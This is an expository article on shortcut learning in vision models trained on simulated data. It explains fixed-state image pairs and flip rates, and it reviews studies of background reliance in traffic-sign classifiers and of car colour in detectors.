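# Shortcuts in vision models trained on simulated data, and how pairs of images with the same underlying state reveal them

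## Shortcuts, nuisance factors and pairs of images that share one state

A vision model is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes in an image and returns an answer about it, such as which sign the picture contains, where a cube lies on a table, or how far to turn the steering wheel. Engineers collect many images with the right answers (the labels). An optimisation procedure, rather than a person, then finds a rule for getting from image to answer by adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs on those images are close to the labels. Any rule that fits the labels will do, so if every stop sign in the training images stands in front of trees, a rule about trees can fit as well as a rule about signs.

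Real images with exact labels are slow to collect, and some situations, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage. Many research groups therefore train on images from a simulator, a program that stores a three-dimensional scene and computes the picture that a camera at a given spot would take of it. Labelling these images takes almost no extra work because the program already stores the facts about the scene. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network this way to locate simple solids on a table. Each training example paired a rendered image with the coordinates of the object's centre of mass, taken directly from the simulator, and they could make hundreds of thousands of these examples. For testing, they took 480 real photographs, lining up each object by hand on a grid.

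### Regularities of a simulated world

A simulated world is far smaller than the real one and is built from a limited set of objects. Driving research relies heavily on CARLA, an open-source simulator of towns, traffic and weather. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) observe in *Fail2Drive* that the scenarios that come with CARLA reuse a small set of assets (ready-made models of cars, cones, signs and people), and that researchers typically test driving models on the same scenarios they trained them on.

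Paint colour is a simple example. According to CARLA's *2nd. Actors and blueprints*, a chapter of the simulator's manual, one line of code sets a car's colour. Adjustable attributes come with a list of recommended values, and the manual's sample code picks from that list. If two car models have different colour lists, colour helps to tell them apart in every image made with such a script, even though colour and model need not be related outside the simulator.

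Scripts add regular patterns of behaviour. In CARLA's stock scenarios, roadworks have familiar cones and a familiar warning sign, parked cars stand at a standard angle, and the vehicles that take the right of way from the model's car are emergency vehicles. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven driving models on pairs of routes that had the same location and traffic but differed in details like these. They scored each run from 0 to 100 on a mixture of driving quality and success. When they removed the cones from a roadworks site but left the large warning sign, the score of the planner PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0, though the site still blocked the lane. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a lone mailbox on the centre line, which was not in its way but stood roughly where a cone would stand. SimLingo, which drives using one front camera, had its score fall from 75.74 to 56.12 when they removed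 the main warning sign.

PlanT 2.0 receives object positions directly from the simulator, not images, so poor rendering cannot explain its failure. The regularity it relied on was in the script. The study's headline figure, an average fall of 22.8% in success rate, is a weaker measure of this kind of reliance because some of the route pairs also change the correct action. For example, the car should stop when trucks block the full width of the road.

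### Shortcut learning

Earlier writers discussed shortcuts under other names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but responded to signals unrelated to the sums. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brings this work together and defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In their smallest demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when position no longer indicated shape.

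An ordinary test uses new images with the same arrangement. Developers split one collection at random into a training part and a test part, so both follow the same distribution (i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed). A model that relies on position then scores the same as one that relies on shape. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that the validation images, which developers use to choose between candidate models, often contain the same correlation. Neither model selection nor the final test then reveals the fault.

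Robots that learn in simulation commonly do worse on real hardware, a difference roboticists call the reality gap. Geirhos and colleagues suggest viewing this gap as a consequence of shortcut learning, because the system has adapted to specific details of the simulation.

### One state, two images

Some notation makes the fault precise. Let *s* be the **state**: the facts about a scene that fix the right answer, such as where the objects are and what they are doing. Let *n* be the **nuisance factors**: anything that changes the image but should not change the answer to the task at hand, such as paint colour, lighting or background. The simulator is then a function *g* that turns the two into an image,

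*x* = *g*(*s*, *n*),

and the right answer *y* depends on *s* alone. A **spurious correlation** is a link between a nuisance factor and the right answer that holds in the training data but need not hold in use. A **shortcut** is a model's reliance on a spurious correlation in place of the state.

Because *g* takes *s* and *n* as separate inputs, a researcher can vary one while holding the other fixed. The images *g*(*s*, *n*) and *g*(*s*, *n*′) form a **fixed-state pair**. They differ only in a chosen nuisance factor and have the same right answer, so a model that answers them differently has responded to the nuisance factor. The images *g*(*s*, *n*) and *g*(*s*′, *n*) form a **state-change pair**, which has the same nuisance factors but different states and different right answers.

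Photographs seldom allow researchers to change one thing and keep everything else the same. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) notes that a real drive records only one outcome per episode, while the CARLA simulator can run the same world again. In that benchmark, the model's own car and the other vehicle follow predefined motion scripts, so the rest of the world replays identically when the researchers change one thing. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) uses collected images, where a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and stroke width. The researchers therefore represented each image by a network's internal numbers and matched a set of 2s one to one with a set of 3s, minimizing the total distance. They call the pairs approximate, and the pairs match in style only to the extent that a small distance means a similar style.

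The field has no single name for a fixed-state pair. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) uses "matched counterfactual pairs", and *It's Not Just More Demos* (D'urso, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses "paired observations". Other researchers use "counterfactual" for pairs in which the state changes. For *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) rendered "counterfactual sets" in CARLA that show a street with and without a pedestrian, or a bicycle moving left and then right. They asked the models about these differences, so the state changes within each set.

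### A worked example: the braking car

Suppose a model must decide from one image whether the car ahead is braking. Half the cars in the training images are braking; 90% of those are red, and 90% of the others are blue. The brake lamp is hidden in 40% of the images, equally often whatever the car's color and whether or not it is braking. The trained model uses the lamp whenever it is visible and makes no mistakes on those images. When the lamp is hidden, the model uses the paint color instead, predicting that red cars are braking and blue cars are not.

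On an ordinary test, with the same mixture of colours as in training, the model is right in all of the 60% of images that show the lamp and in nine tenths of the rest:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96

If the testers paint the cars at random, colour is right half the time:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80

If they reverse the link, so that 90% of the braking cars are blue and 90% of the others red, colour is right one time in ten:

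0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64

Now take fixed-state pairs, each showing one scene with the car once in red and once in blue. Where the lamp is visible the answer stays the same. Where it is not, the answer always changes. The **flip rate**, which is the share of fixed-state pairs on which the model gives two different answers, is therefore

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40

So the model's answer depends on paint in 40% of images, but its error rate on the ordinary test is only 4%, because it errs only when the lamp is hidden and the car has the unusual colour (0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04). A developer who looked through the errors would see cars with hidden brake lamps and could reasonably attribute the errors to hard images.

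The ordinary test hides the fault and also rewards it. A model that uses the lamp in the same way but answers "not braking" whenever the lamp is hidden scores 80% on all three tests, and anyone who chooses by the ordinary test will discard it for the model with the shortcut. The optimisation procedure has not gone wrong. If nothing else in the image shows whether the car is braking, colour is the best evidence available for as long as the 90% link holds, but that link is an accident of the training set.

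The exceptions, blue cars that brake and red cars that do not, might teach the network to rely less on color. *DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai et al., 2021) studied this kind of effect using artificial images with six controlled factors, including shape, hue and position. It calls a factor that correlates with the right answer a "shortcut opportunity", and cases that weaken the correlation "generalization opportunities". Common networks did exploit rare exceptions, but they made only limited use of training data that showed some combinations of two factors and left them to generalize to the rest. In the braking example, exceptions can teach a network to prefer the lamp when it is present, but they cannot help with the other 40% of images, which contain no better evidence than color.

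### Why a flip rate needs a companion

A model that answers "not braking" to every image has a flip rate of zero, because its answer never changes, whatever the car's colour. A low flip rate therefore shows that the chosen nuisance factor has little effect on a model's answers to the test images, but not whether the state has any effect. State-change pairs test for that effect. Each pair shows a car of the same colour in both images, braking in one and not in the other, and the measure is the share of pairs for which the model gets both answers right.

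| Rule the model follows | Ordinary test | Random colour | Reversed colour | Flip rate | State-change pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp if visible, otherwise colour | 96% | 80% | 64% | 40% | 60% |
| Lamp if visible, otherwise "not braking" | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Colour only | 90% | 50% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Always "not braking" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The top two rows differ in flip rate but agree on state-change pairs, as expected, because both models make the same use of the lamp. The three accuracy figures in the top row come from one unchanged model. They differ because accuracy depends on how strongly colour correlates with braking in the test set. The flip rate is 40% in all three settings, provided that the lamp is out of sight equally often. Measuring the flip rate also requires no labels, because the tester only needs to know that the right answer is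 the same for both images.

### Other measures on the same pairs

Many models output a quantity rather than a category, so their predictions cannot flip from one category to another. A robot arm's controller, for example, outputs joint movements, which will differ slightly between almost any two images. D'urso and colleagues measure this difference as "action drift". They feed the controller both images of a pair, rescale each component of the predicted actions by its usual spread so that large joint movements do not dominate small ones, and subtract one action from the other. Action drift is the length of this difference, averaged over a stretch of time steps. They note that drift does not measure error, because both predicted actions may be wrong. It also has no natural threshold, because how much drift matters depends on how precise the task is.

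A tester can also compare the two images inside the network. Each layer turns an image into a long list of numbers, called features. Sarkar takes the features of both images at a chosen layer and averages the squared differences over the list. If this distance is zero, everything the network computes from those features alone, including its answer, is the same for both images. A large distance doesn't prove that the answers differ, since later layers may discard the difference. Adding the same distance to the training loss creates an **invariance penalty**, a term that increases the loss when the features differ between the two images of a fixed-state pair.

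An earlier measure comes from Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*. They wanted to compare two families of image classifiers trained on photographs, and to do it with rendered objects in a kitchen scene: 92 object models under 27 kinds of lighting, 272,000 images in all. Plain accuracy would have misled them. A classifier may do badly on a rendered hammer because it copes poorly with rendered images in general, and that has no bearing on whether it can cope with a hammer seen from above. So they picked a reference condition under which recognition is easy, such as a camera at 45 degrees, and counted only the cases that the classifier got right there. The "proportion of correct conserved predictions" is

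(cases right under the reference condition and still right after the change) ÷ (cases right under the reference condition).

For the best classifier in the study the figure was around 73% when the camera moved to look straight down.

In the braking car example, with red paint as the reference condition and equal numbers of braking and other cars, the model is right about every red car whose lamp is visible (60% of all cases) and about the braking cars whose lamps are hidden (20%). After a change to blue, the 60% stay right and the 20% turn wrong, so the measure is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 75%. Ruiz and colleagues also define a version that counts every case, whether or not the model was right at the start. With one change per scene, that version equals one minus the flip rate, here 60%. It also includes changes from wrong to right, which the stricter measure leaves out. Ruiz and colleagues saw some of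 these changes when they put an object such as a red die in front of the target, a sign that neighbouring objects were influencing the classifier.

Their results are evidence about robustness more than about shortcuts. Turning, shrinking or covering an object leaves its correct label unchanged but removes evidence of what it is, and a classifier may misclassify it for that reason alone. Repainting a car usually removes no such evidence, so a change in the prediction is much easier to interpret.

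### Two assumptions behind every pair

A flip is evidence of a shortcut only if the state is the same in both images. Simulators can change the state without warning. Sarkar built a small image generator in which the setting for an object's drawing style also changed its size, by +30% for "rough" and −21% for "sketchy". He then measured how strongly each setting affected a classifier's errors. Compared with a clean generator, the statistic for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and the one for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6, so an effect of size was wrongly attributed to style. In an **invalid pair** like this, an edit meant to keep the state fixed also changes the state or something else the model can see. The braking car is a milder example. A lit red lamp stands out less against red paint than against blue, so repainting the car may change how visible the lamp is. A flip could then come from poor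 contrast, even if the model doesn't rely on colour itself.

The other assumption is that the factor has no bearing on the task. Whether a factor is a nuisance depends on the task. Paint doesn't matter for judging whether a car is braking, but it matters a lot for judging whether it is a fire engine. D'urso and colleagues go further and argue that a factor's relevance can change from state to state within one task, so that a shadow or surface texture may be irrelevant at one moment and reveal how an object is lying at another. A flip on a pair that differs in such a cue may be correct, and a model trained never to flip there loses information it needs.

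### Domain randomisation

The best-known remedy, **domain randomisation**, rests on the same assumptions. It means training on simulated images whose nuisance factors are drawn at random, so that none of them predicts the answer. Tobin and colleagues introduced it for object localisation in the 2017 study of solids on a table. For every training image they randomised the textures of the objects, table, floor and robot, the number and position of the lights, the position and angle of the camera within narrow limits, and the number of irrelevant objects, from 0 to 10. The textures were plain colours, gradients or checker patterns, with no attempt at realism. Since any solid could have any colour, only shape and size could identify it. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, against 0.3 to 0.5 cm on its simulated training images, although it had not trained on any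 real images of the task.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) formalises the method as drawing *s* and *n* independently, rendering *g*(*s*, *n*), and minimising the average loss over both. If the label does not depend on *n*, this pushes the network towards a prediction that ignores *n*. For the braking car, it means choosing the paint colour by coin toss. Colour then carries no information about braking, so a model can only guess when the lamp is hidden, and it scores 80% whatever colours appear in the test. That is 16 points below the shortcut model on the ordinary test, but 16 points above it when the link between colour and braking is reversed.

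Randomising surface appearance does not remove regularities that nobody thought to vary or that the designers chose to keep. Tobin and colleagues kept the table height constant because a single uncalibrated camera gives too little information to recover depth as well. Their detector could therefore rely on that height, and its estimates would presumably have been inaccurate on a taller table.

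## Traffic signs whose background predicts the sign

In Germany, signs warning of wildlife usually stand on country roads and signs warning of children usually stand in towns, so the background is a weak clue to which sign it is. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, rendered signs with and without this link and compared classifiers trained on them. Their tests gave little support to the popular rule of thumb that a healthy classifier relies on the object and that heavy use of the background suggests a spurious correlation.

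### Earlier work with photographs

The best-known study of backgrounds in object recognition is *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020). It grouped part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. Xiao and colleagues cut out the objects and pasted each onto a background from either another image of the same class or an image of a random class. Both versions carry the same marks of cutting and pasting, so a difference in accuracy between them should come from what the background shows. Accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower on random-class backgrounds for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points lower for networks trained on the nine classes alone. Networks trained on backgrounds with the object removed got roughly 40–50% of images right, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the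 objects, the researchers could find a background that made a classifier answer with the background's class.

The more accurate networks in the comparison extracted more information from backgrounds and also lost less accuracy when the background was misleading, so the researchers did not conclude that all use of background is bad.

Current work still finds the effect. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, used one group of ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest way of assigning eight kinds of background to eight kinds of object, which put aeroplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea. On new photographs, 14 classifiers from outside that group averaged 43.7% correct on this assignment and 50.3% on random ones. Li excluded six other classifiers from outside the group because simply pasting objects back onto their own backgrounds changed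 their number of correct answers by more than 8 in 800.

Accuracy can fall much further when the background nearly determines the label. In Waterbirds, a data set of birds pasted onto land or water, about 95% of the training images show a bird in its usual habitat. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a standard network on this data set and measured 74.9% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When they removed the training images of birds outside their usual habitat, that accuracy fell to 33.4%.

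### Six data sets from one renderer

*Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2024) renders the traffic signs with a pipeline built to avoid pasting signs into images. The pipeline starts from a clean drawing of a sign, fades the colours and overlays a grey mask for dirt and old stickers. A generative network, trained on more than 200 worn signs, turns this template into a realistic surface. The program then mounts the sign on a pole inside an environment map, a panoramic photograph that supplies both the background and the light falling on the sign, and may add the shadow of a tree. Finally, it adds the faults of a real camera, including wrong exposure, poor white balance, noise and motion blur. Each image comes with a mask of the sign's pixels and a record of the randomly chosen settings.

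The renderings are fairly realistic. A network trained only on them recognised 98.2% to 98.3% of the real signs in a standard German benchmark, compared with 99.9% for a network trained on the benchmark's own photographs.

For the background study, the group chose 82 classes of sign and 140 environment maps, 70 urban and 70 natural. In the "correlated" data sets, each sign appears in the surroundings (urban, natural or either) where the German traffic code makes it most likely. In the "uncorrelated" sets, the program draws the map at random from all 140. Each version has three levels of camera variation, which makes six data sets, each with 41,000 training images and 49,200 test images. The frontal sets have no rotation, and the sideways angle in the high-variation sets has a standard deviation of 26.6°. The group also balanced the shapes (25 round, 25 triangular and 25 rectangular signs,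 plus seven others) and spread colours across the two environments as evenly as they could.

They did not manage to match the lighting between urban and natural maps. Thirteen urban maps and four natural ones show night scenes, and artificial light appears in thirteen urban maps but only one natural map. In the correlated sets, lamps therefore light typically urban signs more often than typically rural ones. A network could learn this difference from the sign's own surface without using the background, and any measure based on where the evidence lies in the image would count that as healthy.

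### How the saliency scores work

On each data set, the group trained ConvNeXt-Small and ConvNeXt-Tiny, two sizes of one modern design, and the older ResNet50. To estimate how much each network relied on the background, they used saliency methods, which score how much each region of an image contributed to a prediction.

One of these was Kernel SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are regions of the image and the winnings are the network's score for a class. Let *f*(*S*) be the score when only the regions in the set *S* are visible and the rest are blanked out. With *M* regions in total, region *i* receives

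φᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. This is the average change in score from revealing region *i*, taken over all the orders in which one could reveal the regions. Sielemann and colleagues divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid of squares, 32 pixels wide. Forty-nine squares have about 560 trillion possible combinations, so Kernel SHAP samples some of them (1,000 per image in this study) and estimates the values with a weighted linear regression.

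The other method was GradCAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It blanks nothing out. A convolutional network computes a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern at each position. GradCAM takes the last such stack and computes how steeply the class score *y* would rise if the values in feature map *Aᵏ* rose a little. The average of these slopes over the map's *Z* positions is its weight:

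αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*Aᵏ*ᵢⱼ.

The saliency map is the weighted sum Σₖ αₖ*Aᵏ* with negative values set to zero, so it keeps only positions that count in favour of the class.

With either method, the group then computed a **pixel ratio**, the share of the image's positive importance that lies inside the sign's mask. In the paper that introduced the pipeline, Sielemann and colleagues had taken a higher ratio to mean a better explanation. They had also found that the ratio for a single network fell from 0.74 to 0.58 as they added motion blur to the images. The network had not changed, so the ratio depends partly on the images used to measure it.

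### What correlated training changed

Sielemann and colleagues measured every network on the same 16,400 frontal test images with correlated backgrounds. The table shows how much higher the pixel ratio was after training with uncorrelated backgrounds than after training with correlated ones. A positive number means training with correlated backgrounds moved importance towards the background.

| Network | Method | Frontal | Medium variation | High variation |
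|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | Kernel SHAP | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Kernel SHAP | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| ResNet50 | Kernel SHAP | 0.011 | 0.006 | −0.003 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | GradCAM | −0.041 | 0.039 | 0.050 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | GradCAM | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.077 |
| ResNet50 | GradCAM | 0.014 | −0.006 | 0.004 |

Most of the differences are in the expected direction. With Kernel SHAP, the effect appeared in eight of nine comparisons and ranged from 0.0049 to 0.0257, on ratios of roughly 0.62 to 0.74. The exception was ResNet50 at high camera variation. With GradCAM, the exceptions were ResNet50 at medium variation and ConvNeXt-Small on frontal images, and the effects elsewhere ranged from 0.0038 to 0.1284.

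The frontal ConvNeXt-Small result is troubling because Kernel SHAP and GradCAM disagree about the same two networks on the same images. One method assigns more importance to the background after correlated training and the other assigns less, and the GradCAM difference is larger than any Kernel SHAP difference. The study calls the overall trend significant because the confidence intervals are narrow, at most ±0.0035 for Kernel SHAP, but those intervals cover only the variation between images. Each ratio comes from a single training run, and a second run with different starting weights might shift it by as much as the effect itself. The consistent direction across networks is better evidence than any single difference.

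The group measured accuracy over three training runs and found that it differed very little between the four combinations of correlated or uncorrelated training and test sets. They made 18 comparisons, one for each combination of network, level of camera variation and stage of training (best or last). In 16 of them, accuracy was lowest with correlated training and an uncorrelated test, as reliance on the background would produce. Both exceptions were ResNet50 at high variation. After its last round of training on correlated frontal images, for example, ConvNeXt-Small scored 99.89% on the correlated test and 99.80% on the uncorrelated one, a difference of about 44 images out of 49,200.

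Even that overstates the effect of training on correlated images. ConvNeXt-Small trained on uncorrelated images also did better on the correlated test (99.88% against 99.83%), so the correlated frontal images seem to be slightly easier for any network. Subtracting this 0.05-point difference leaves about 0.04 points, or some 20 images, due to what the network learned from the correlation.

The correlation also helped on correlated tests, where networks trained on correlated data always beat those trained on uncorrelated data, by up to 0.04 points. The group's permutation test gives p = 0.0001 for this advantage, though its 54 pairs include two stages of each training run and so are not fully independent. If signs on real roads stand in their usual places, a network that uses the surroundings will be right slightly more often. It will be less accurate where signs stand in unusual places. On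 the uncorrelated tests, networks trained on correlated data scored between 0.01 and 0.08 points lower than those trained on uncorrelated data.

The loss is small compared with the tens of points lost on Waterbirds, most likely because these signs are easy to recognise. They fill much of the image and are designed to be told apart at a glance, so a network seldom needs another clue. The background is also a weak clue. A rural background rules out many of the 82 classes but cannot separate a left bend from a right bend. In the braking-car example, colour mattered only when the lamp was out of sight. In these data sets, the sign itself corresponds to the lamp, and it is nearly always visible.

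### The outline of a sign

The largest changes in pixel ratio came from training each network on signs of only one shape, with the background correlation left in place. Sielemann and colleagues used the correlated images with medium camera variation and compared each network's Kernel SHAP ratio with that of the same design trained on all 82 classes. The ratio rose every time, by 0.027 to 0.080, with the largest increases for triangular signs. The smallest increase was larger than the largest Kernel SHAP effect of removing the background correlation.

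Their explanation is that when sign classes differ in shape, the outline helps to identify a sign, and a network can find the outline only by comparing the sign with its background. Pixels just outside the edge therefore contribute legitimately to the right answer. When every sign is a triangle, the outline no longer distinguishes the classes, so those pixels matter less. This explanation fits the results, but the single-shape networks also had fewer training images and only 25 classes to separate instead of 82, and either difference could account for part of the gain.

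The finding matters for how researchers grade saliency methods. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of circles, squares and triangles on busy picture-book backgrounds. Because every class has the same distribution of backgrounds, the benchmark counts any importance a method assigns to the background as an error. But the classes are shapes, and a network recognises a shape by its border. A method that marked a thin band of background around a triangle would lose points even though it might be describing the network correctly.

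Background importance is therefore weak evidence of a harmful shortcut. It can arise because the background correlates with the sign by accident, because signs really do tend to stand in certain places, or because the model uses background pixels to detect edges. The pixel ratio combines all three effects, so it can't show which one is responsible.

### Importance and dependence

A more basic difficulty is that Kernel SHAP's saliency scores compare a region with a blank, while a fixed-state pair compares it with something else that could really be there.

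A small example with only two regions, the sign and its background, makes the difference concrete. Suppose a network's score for the correct class is 0 when both regions are blank, 0.7 with the sign alone, 0.1 with the background alone and 1.0 with both. The Shapley values are

sign: ½ × [(0.7 − 0) + (1.0 − 0.1)] = 0.8

background: ½ × [(0.1 − 0) + (1.0 − 0.7)] = 0.2

and the pixel ratio is 0.8. Now imagine two networks that both produce these four numbers for a wildlife sign in front of a forest. Put the sign in front of a street, and network A still gives the correct class a score of 1.0. It needs some background to make out the triangle, and any background will do. Network B's score for the correct class drops to 0.3, and it answers "children". The two networks have identical saliency maps for the forest image, yet one has a shortcut and the other does not. Showing them the second image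 separates them immediately.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind. It applies to methods, such as SHAP, whose scores add up to the difference between the network's output and a baseline, and which treat features separately when the network does. It does not cover GradCAM. For networks of ordinary complexity, someone using such a method without further assumptions about the network cannot in general predict better than random guessing whether changing a feature would change the output. A score of zero therefore does not show that the network ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which is what a pair test does.

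Experiments on images have found similar failures. In an example from *Lost in Context* (2024), the saliency map highlights a sofa, although the lakeside setting influences the prediction. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to rely on an artificial patch and misclassified an image without one. GradCAM could not reveal the cause because the image had no patch to highlight.

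Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested several saliency methods on networks in which they had planted shortcuts. The methods could identify a visible cue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, when the user knew what to look for. They did worse on a blurred background, and they sometimes pointed to a cue that the network did not use. The researchers judged the saliency maps against a test on pairs of images, which established which networks had a shortcut. They added the cue to images that lacked it and counted how often the network's answer changed to the class that had appeared with the cue in training.

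*HullProbe* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) adds direct evidence that flips track the harm from a shortcut. Mohammad and Younis trained ship classifiers on images where the hull colour, the background or a small watermark was correlated with the label. They applied several known remedies, which varied in effect, then recoloured the cue and counted how many answers changed. Across 35 trained networks, the flip rate correlated at −0.97 with accuracy on the group of images classified least accurately. When they swapped ship parts instead of changing colours, the correlation was −0.94 across 45 networks. These shortcuts were strong and deliberately planted, so the correlations may not hold for faint ones like those in the sign study.

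Results in the sign study hint that the importance attributed to the background does not always match how much a model depends on it. On frontal images, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Small trained on correlated data both lost 0.09 points when the backgrounds stopped matching, although ConvNeXt-Small's Kernel SHAP ratio had shifted more than twice as far. The equal losses seem to conflict with the study's suggestion that ResNet50 draws few useful clues from backgrounds, which is based partly on how little its pixel ratio changed.

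### One sign before two backgrounds

Sielemann and colleagues compared whole data sets. Signs in the correlated set have no counterparts with the same dirt, shadow and exposure in the uncorrelated set, so the comparison gives averages and cannot show which of a model's answers depend on the background. The same pipeline could produce matched pairs by fixing the sign, its surface, the pole, the camera, the tree and the imaging faults, then rendering the scene once with a natural environment map and once with an urban one.

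Simply swapping the maps would change too much, because the map also lights the sign. A flip might then come from a yellow street lamp rather than the buildings behind the sign. To separate the two, one could render the sign under both kinds of light and use the stored mask to place each version in front of both backgrounds, giving four images per sign. A flip between two images with the same light but different backgrounds would point to the background. All four images should go through the same compositing step, including the two whose light and background match, because pasting alone can alter answers, as Li's excluded classifiers show.

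Some answers would flip with any change of scenery, for instance because a grey sign fades into a grey wall. Image pairs that use two different urban maps would measure how often this happens. If answers flip no more often between town and forest than between one town and another, the network is sensitive to clutter and has not learned where signs usually stand. The wrong answers would also help reveal the shortcut, because a network that has it should misclassify a wildlife sign in a town as a typically urban sign more often than as another rural one.

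But clean frontal signs would yield few flips. A pair can flip only if at least one of the two answers is wrong, so the flip rate cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. For ConvNeXt-Small trained on correlated frontal images, the error rates on the two tests were 0.11% and 0.20%, which gives a limit of 0.31%. The true limit is somewhat higher because many images in the uncorrelated test show a usual background, but it is probably around half a percent. The model's answers therefore almost never depended on the background, even with a shift of 0.026 in the pixel ratio.

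The pairs would be more informative when the sign is hard to read. The pipeline can add motion blur up to 10 pixels long, and its original data set includes images only 22 pixels wide. Rendering the same pairs with increasing blur would show whether the network starts to predict the sign from the background once the sign becomes illegible, and how much blur that takes.

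## Car colour and car detectors

Colour can influence a network's answer more for cars than for traffic signs. A sign has a fixed design, which is usually enough for a network to recognise it, whereas cars come in many shapes, appear at any angle and can block one another from view. Programs called object detectors find cars by drawing boxes on an image and giving each box a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. To decide whether a box matches a particular car, testers compute the overlap (intersection over union, or IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has an overlap of exactly 0.5, a common pass mark.

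### How colour becomes evidence

Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, labelled the colour of more than 50,000 vehicles in three collections of street photographs (KITTI, BDD100K and nuImages). Black, grey and white vehicles made up 69% to 74% of each collection, and more than 80% of the vehicles whose colour the annotators could tell. Green accounted for 0.6% to 1.5%. A vehicle's colour in a photograph depends on the light and the camera as well as the paint. Five annotators labelled the same set of about 3,000 vehicles, and all five agreed on the colour of fewer than half.

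A skew like this can turn colour into evidence. Suppose a shape behind a hedge is as likely to be a car as not. In BDD100K about 1.4% of vehicles are green. If 14% of the other things that produce such shapes are green (the hedge itself, a bin), and colour is otherwise unrelated to shape, then

odds of a car given green = 1 × (0.014 ÷ 0.14) = 0.1,

and the probability of a car falls from 50% to about 9%. For a car in plain view, with odds of 1,000 to 1, the same factor leaves odds of 100 to 1 and changes nothing in practice. Colour therefore matters mainly when the view is poor, as in the braking-car example. Rarity can also hurt more directly, because a network that has seen few green cars has had little chance to learn what green bodywork looks like in shade or glare.

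A detector could also learn to treat colour as evidence of a car. In *Just Drive*, Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) ask whether a network trained in New York would take all yellow boxes for cars because of the taxis. In BDD100K, which includes data from New York, 5.5% of vehicles are yellow, compared with 2.8% in the other two collections.

A simulator can tie colour to cars more tightly because it has few car models, each with a set list of colours. In *Towards Optimal Strategies for Training Self-Driving Perception Models in Simulation*, Acuna, Philion and Fidler (2021) trained networks in the CARLA simulator to map the vehicles around a car from six cameras, then tested them on images of real streets. Performance was sensitive to the number of car models in the training images, but much less so to the range of paint colours.

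That counts against the idea that narrow colour ranges ruin a detector, but it doesn't rule out a colour shortcut. The test averaged over real traffic, in which most cars are black, grey or white, so poor performance on green cars would barely change the average. The maps were also poor overall, with the best method reaching an overlap of 17.84 out of 100, so other faults could easily hide an effect of car colour. One failure that Acuna and colleagues illustrate is an orange bus in a garage, which the network may have missed because of its colour, shape or location.

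### Changing every colour in the street

Older work alters the colours of the whole image. Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei studied segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, person or car. They trained a standard network on real street photographs from the Cityscapes collection and tested it on the usual validation images and on recoloured copies.

| Test images | Mean overlap, all classes | Overlap, vehicles |
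|---|---|---|
| Original colours | 58.5 | 86.3 |
| Greyscale | 36.2 | 49.5 |
| Random colour shifts | 33.3 | 38.6 |
| Inverted colours | 8.5 | 17.0 |

The study's headline figure, a reduction of 85.5%, is the relative fall from 58.5 to 8.5. In percentage points the loss is 50.

Nothing moves between the two versions of a street, so they form a fixed-state pair. But inverting the colours also changes the sky, road and trees, and turns black tyres white. The network could miss a car because the road around it no longer looks like road. The result shows that the network depends heavily on the normal colours of a street, but it gives little evidence about whether a green car is harder to find than a grey one.

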